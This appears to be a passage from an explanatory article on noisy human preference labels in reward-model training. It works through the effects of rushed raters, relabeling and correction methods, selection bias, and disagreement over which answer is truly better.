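On HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot answers, GPT-4o's labels agreed with human preferences 74.7 percent of the time. After people had relabeled 6 percent of the data, a reward model trained with this method reached 89.6 percent. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent with 7 percent relabeled. On HH-RLHF, each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much when Xu and colleagues used the method to choose which labels to replace as when they picked pairs at random. When they ran five rounds without any human labels, accuracy stayed near 75 percent.

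This method could backfire on rushed labels. It assumes that wrong labels conflict with the main pattern, but on short-better pairs 60 percent of the rushed labels are wrong in the same direction. A reward model trained only on rushed labels could learn to prefer the longer answer on those pairs. The 720 correct labels would then look like errors, and the method might reverse some of them without human review.

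The developer can reduce this risk by training the first reward model on the 4,000 unhurried labels and using it to check the rushed ones. If that model always identified the better answer, it would flag exactly the 1,710 rushed labels that are wrong. Relabeling 1,710 rushed labels chosen at random would fix only about 490 errors. A real reward model would be less accurate, and it would miss any mistakes that unhurried raters also tend to make.

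The developer should recheck suspicious labels whether they favor the longer or the shorter answer. Of the 1,710 errors, 1,080 favor the longer answer and 630 the shorter. Fixing only the 1,080 would make labels 90 percent accurate on pairs where the shorter answer is better but leave them at 85 percent where the longer answer is better, which would introduce a slight bias toward short answers.

### If the deadline falls on harder pairs

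So far the platform has assigned the time limit at random. In practice, time limits may affect difficult work more often, for instance because long technical answers use up more of the time. In a variation on the example, 6,000 labels are still rushed, but they include 90 percent of the labels on short-better pairs and 47 percent of those on long-better pairs.

Keeping every label would now leave only 43.5 percent of labels correct on pairs where the shorter answer is better, so the reward model would learn the wrong preference. Discarding the rushed labels would leave 300 labels on such pairs, or 7.5 percent of the data instead of 30 percent, so the reward model would train on few of them.

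A simple comparison of rushed and unhurried labels would also be misleading. Rushed raters would choose the longer answer about 74 percent of the time and unhurried raters 80.5 percent, because most of the unhurried labels would be on pairs where the longer answer is better. Haste would appear to make people favor shorter answers, and a developer who corrected for that would worsen the real bias toward longer answers.

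Using a separate error rate for each pair could help if the developer can predict those rates. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate two error rates for each item, one for each direction. They calibrated it on clean labels for 5 percent of the training data, since error rates generally can't be determined from noisy labels alone. On one dataset, the reward model explained 34 percent of the variation in the clean test labels. With a single error rate for all items, it explained only 10 percent, and without any correction it did worse than guessing the average. The errors were simulated, and each label rated a single answer instead of comparing two, so the results show the value of separate error rates but not how well the method would work on feedback given under real deadlines.

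### If nobody recorded the deadlines

Suppose the time limit was again random, but the platform didn't record which labels were rushed. The developer then can't discard those labels or add a term for them to the model. Using response times to guess which labels were rushed would bring back the selection bias that affects speed filters.

A correction can still work, because it needs only the error rates for the whole mixture, which are 15 percent when the longer answer is better and 46 percent when the shorter one is. Raters choose the longer answer 73.3 percent of the time, so the formula gives (0.733 − 0.46)/0.39, which is again 70 percent. If the developer knows the error rates exactly, the 10,000 labels are worth about 4,770 unhurried ones for this estimate, compared with 5,320 if the platform had recorded the time limits.

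The correction would go out of date if the share of rushed labels changed. If that share rose from 60 to 80 percent, the error rate on short-better pairs would rise from 46 to 53 percent. Without records of the time limits, the developer might not notice that the calibration sample no longer matched the data.

### If there is no agreed truth

The panel in the example always knows which answer is better. But suppose 1,000 of the short-better pairs contain advice, and a second, equally careful panel prefers the longer answer in each of them because it values thoroughness more. The raters' choices would not change.

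By the first panel's standard, rushed raters are right on 40 percent of these pairs and unhurried raters on 75 percent. By the second panel's, rushed raters are right on 60 percent and unhurried raters on 25 percent. The developer would therefore conclude that haste makes judgment much worse or much better, depending on which panel they hired. A larger calibration sample from either panel would make that panel's estimates more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

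Pan and colleagues illustrate label errors with a pair of answers, one offering practical help and the other sympathy. They suppose the practical answer is the true preference, so annotators who value sympathy more count as a source of errors. A developer could unknowingly make the same choice by choosing the annotators.

Asking raters which of their own choices were mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Discarding rushed labels requires no panel, but it still treats unhurried judgment as the right target, which is disputed for questions of taste and value.
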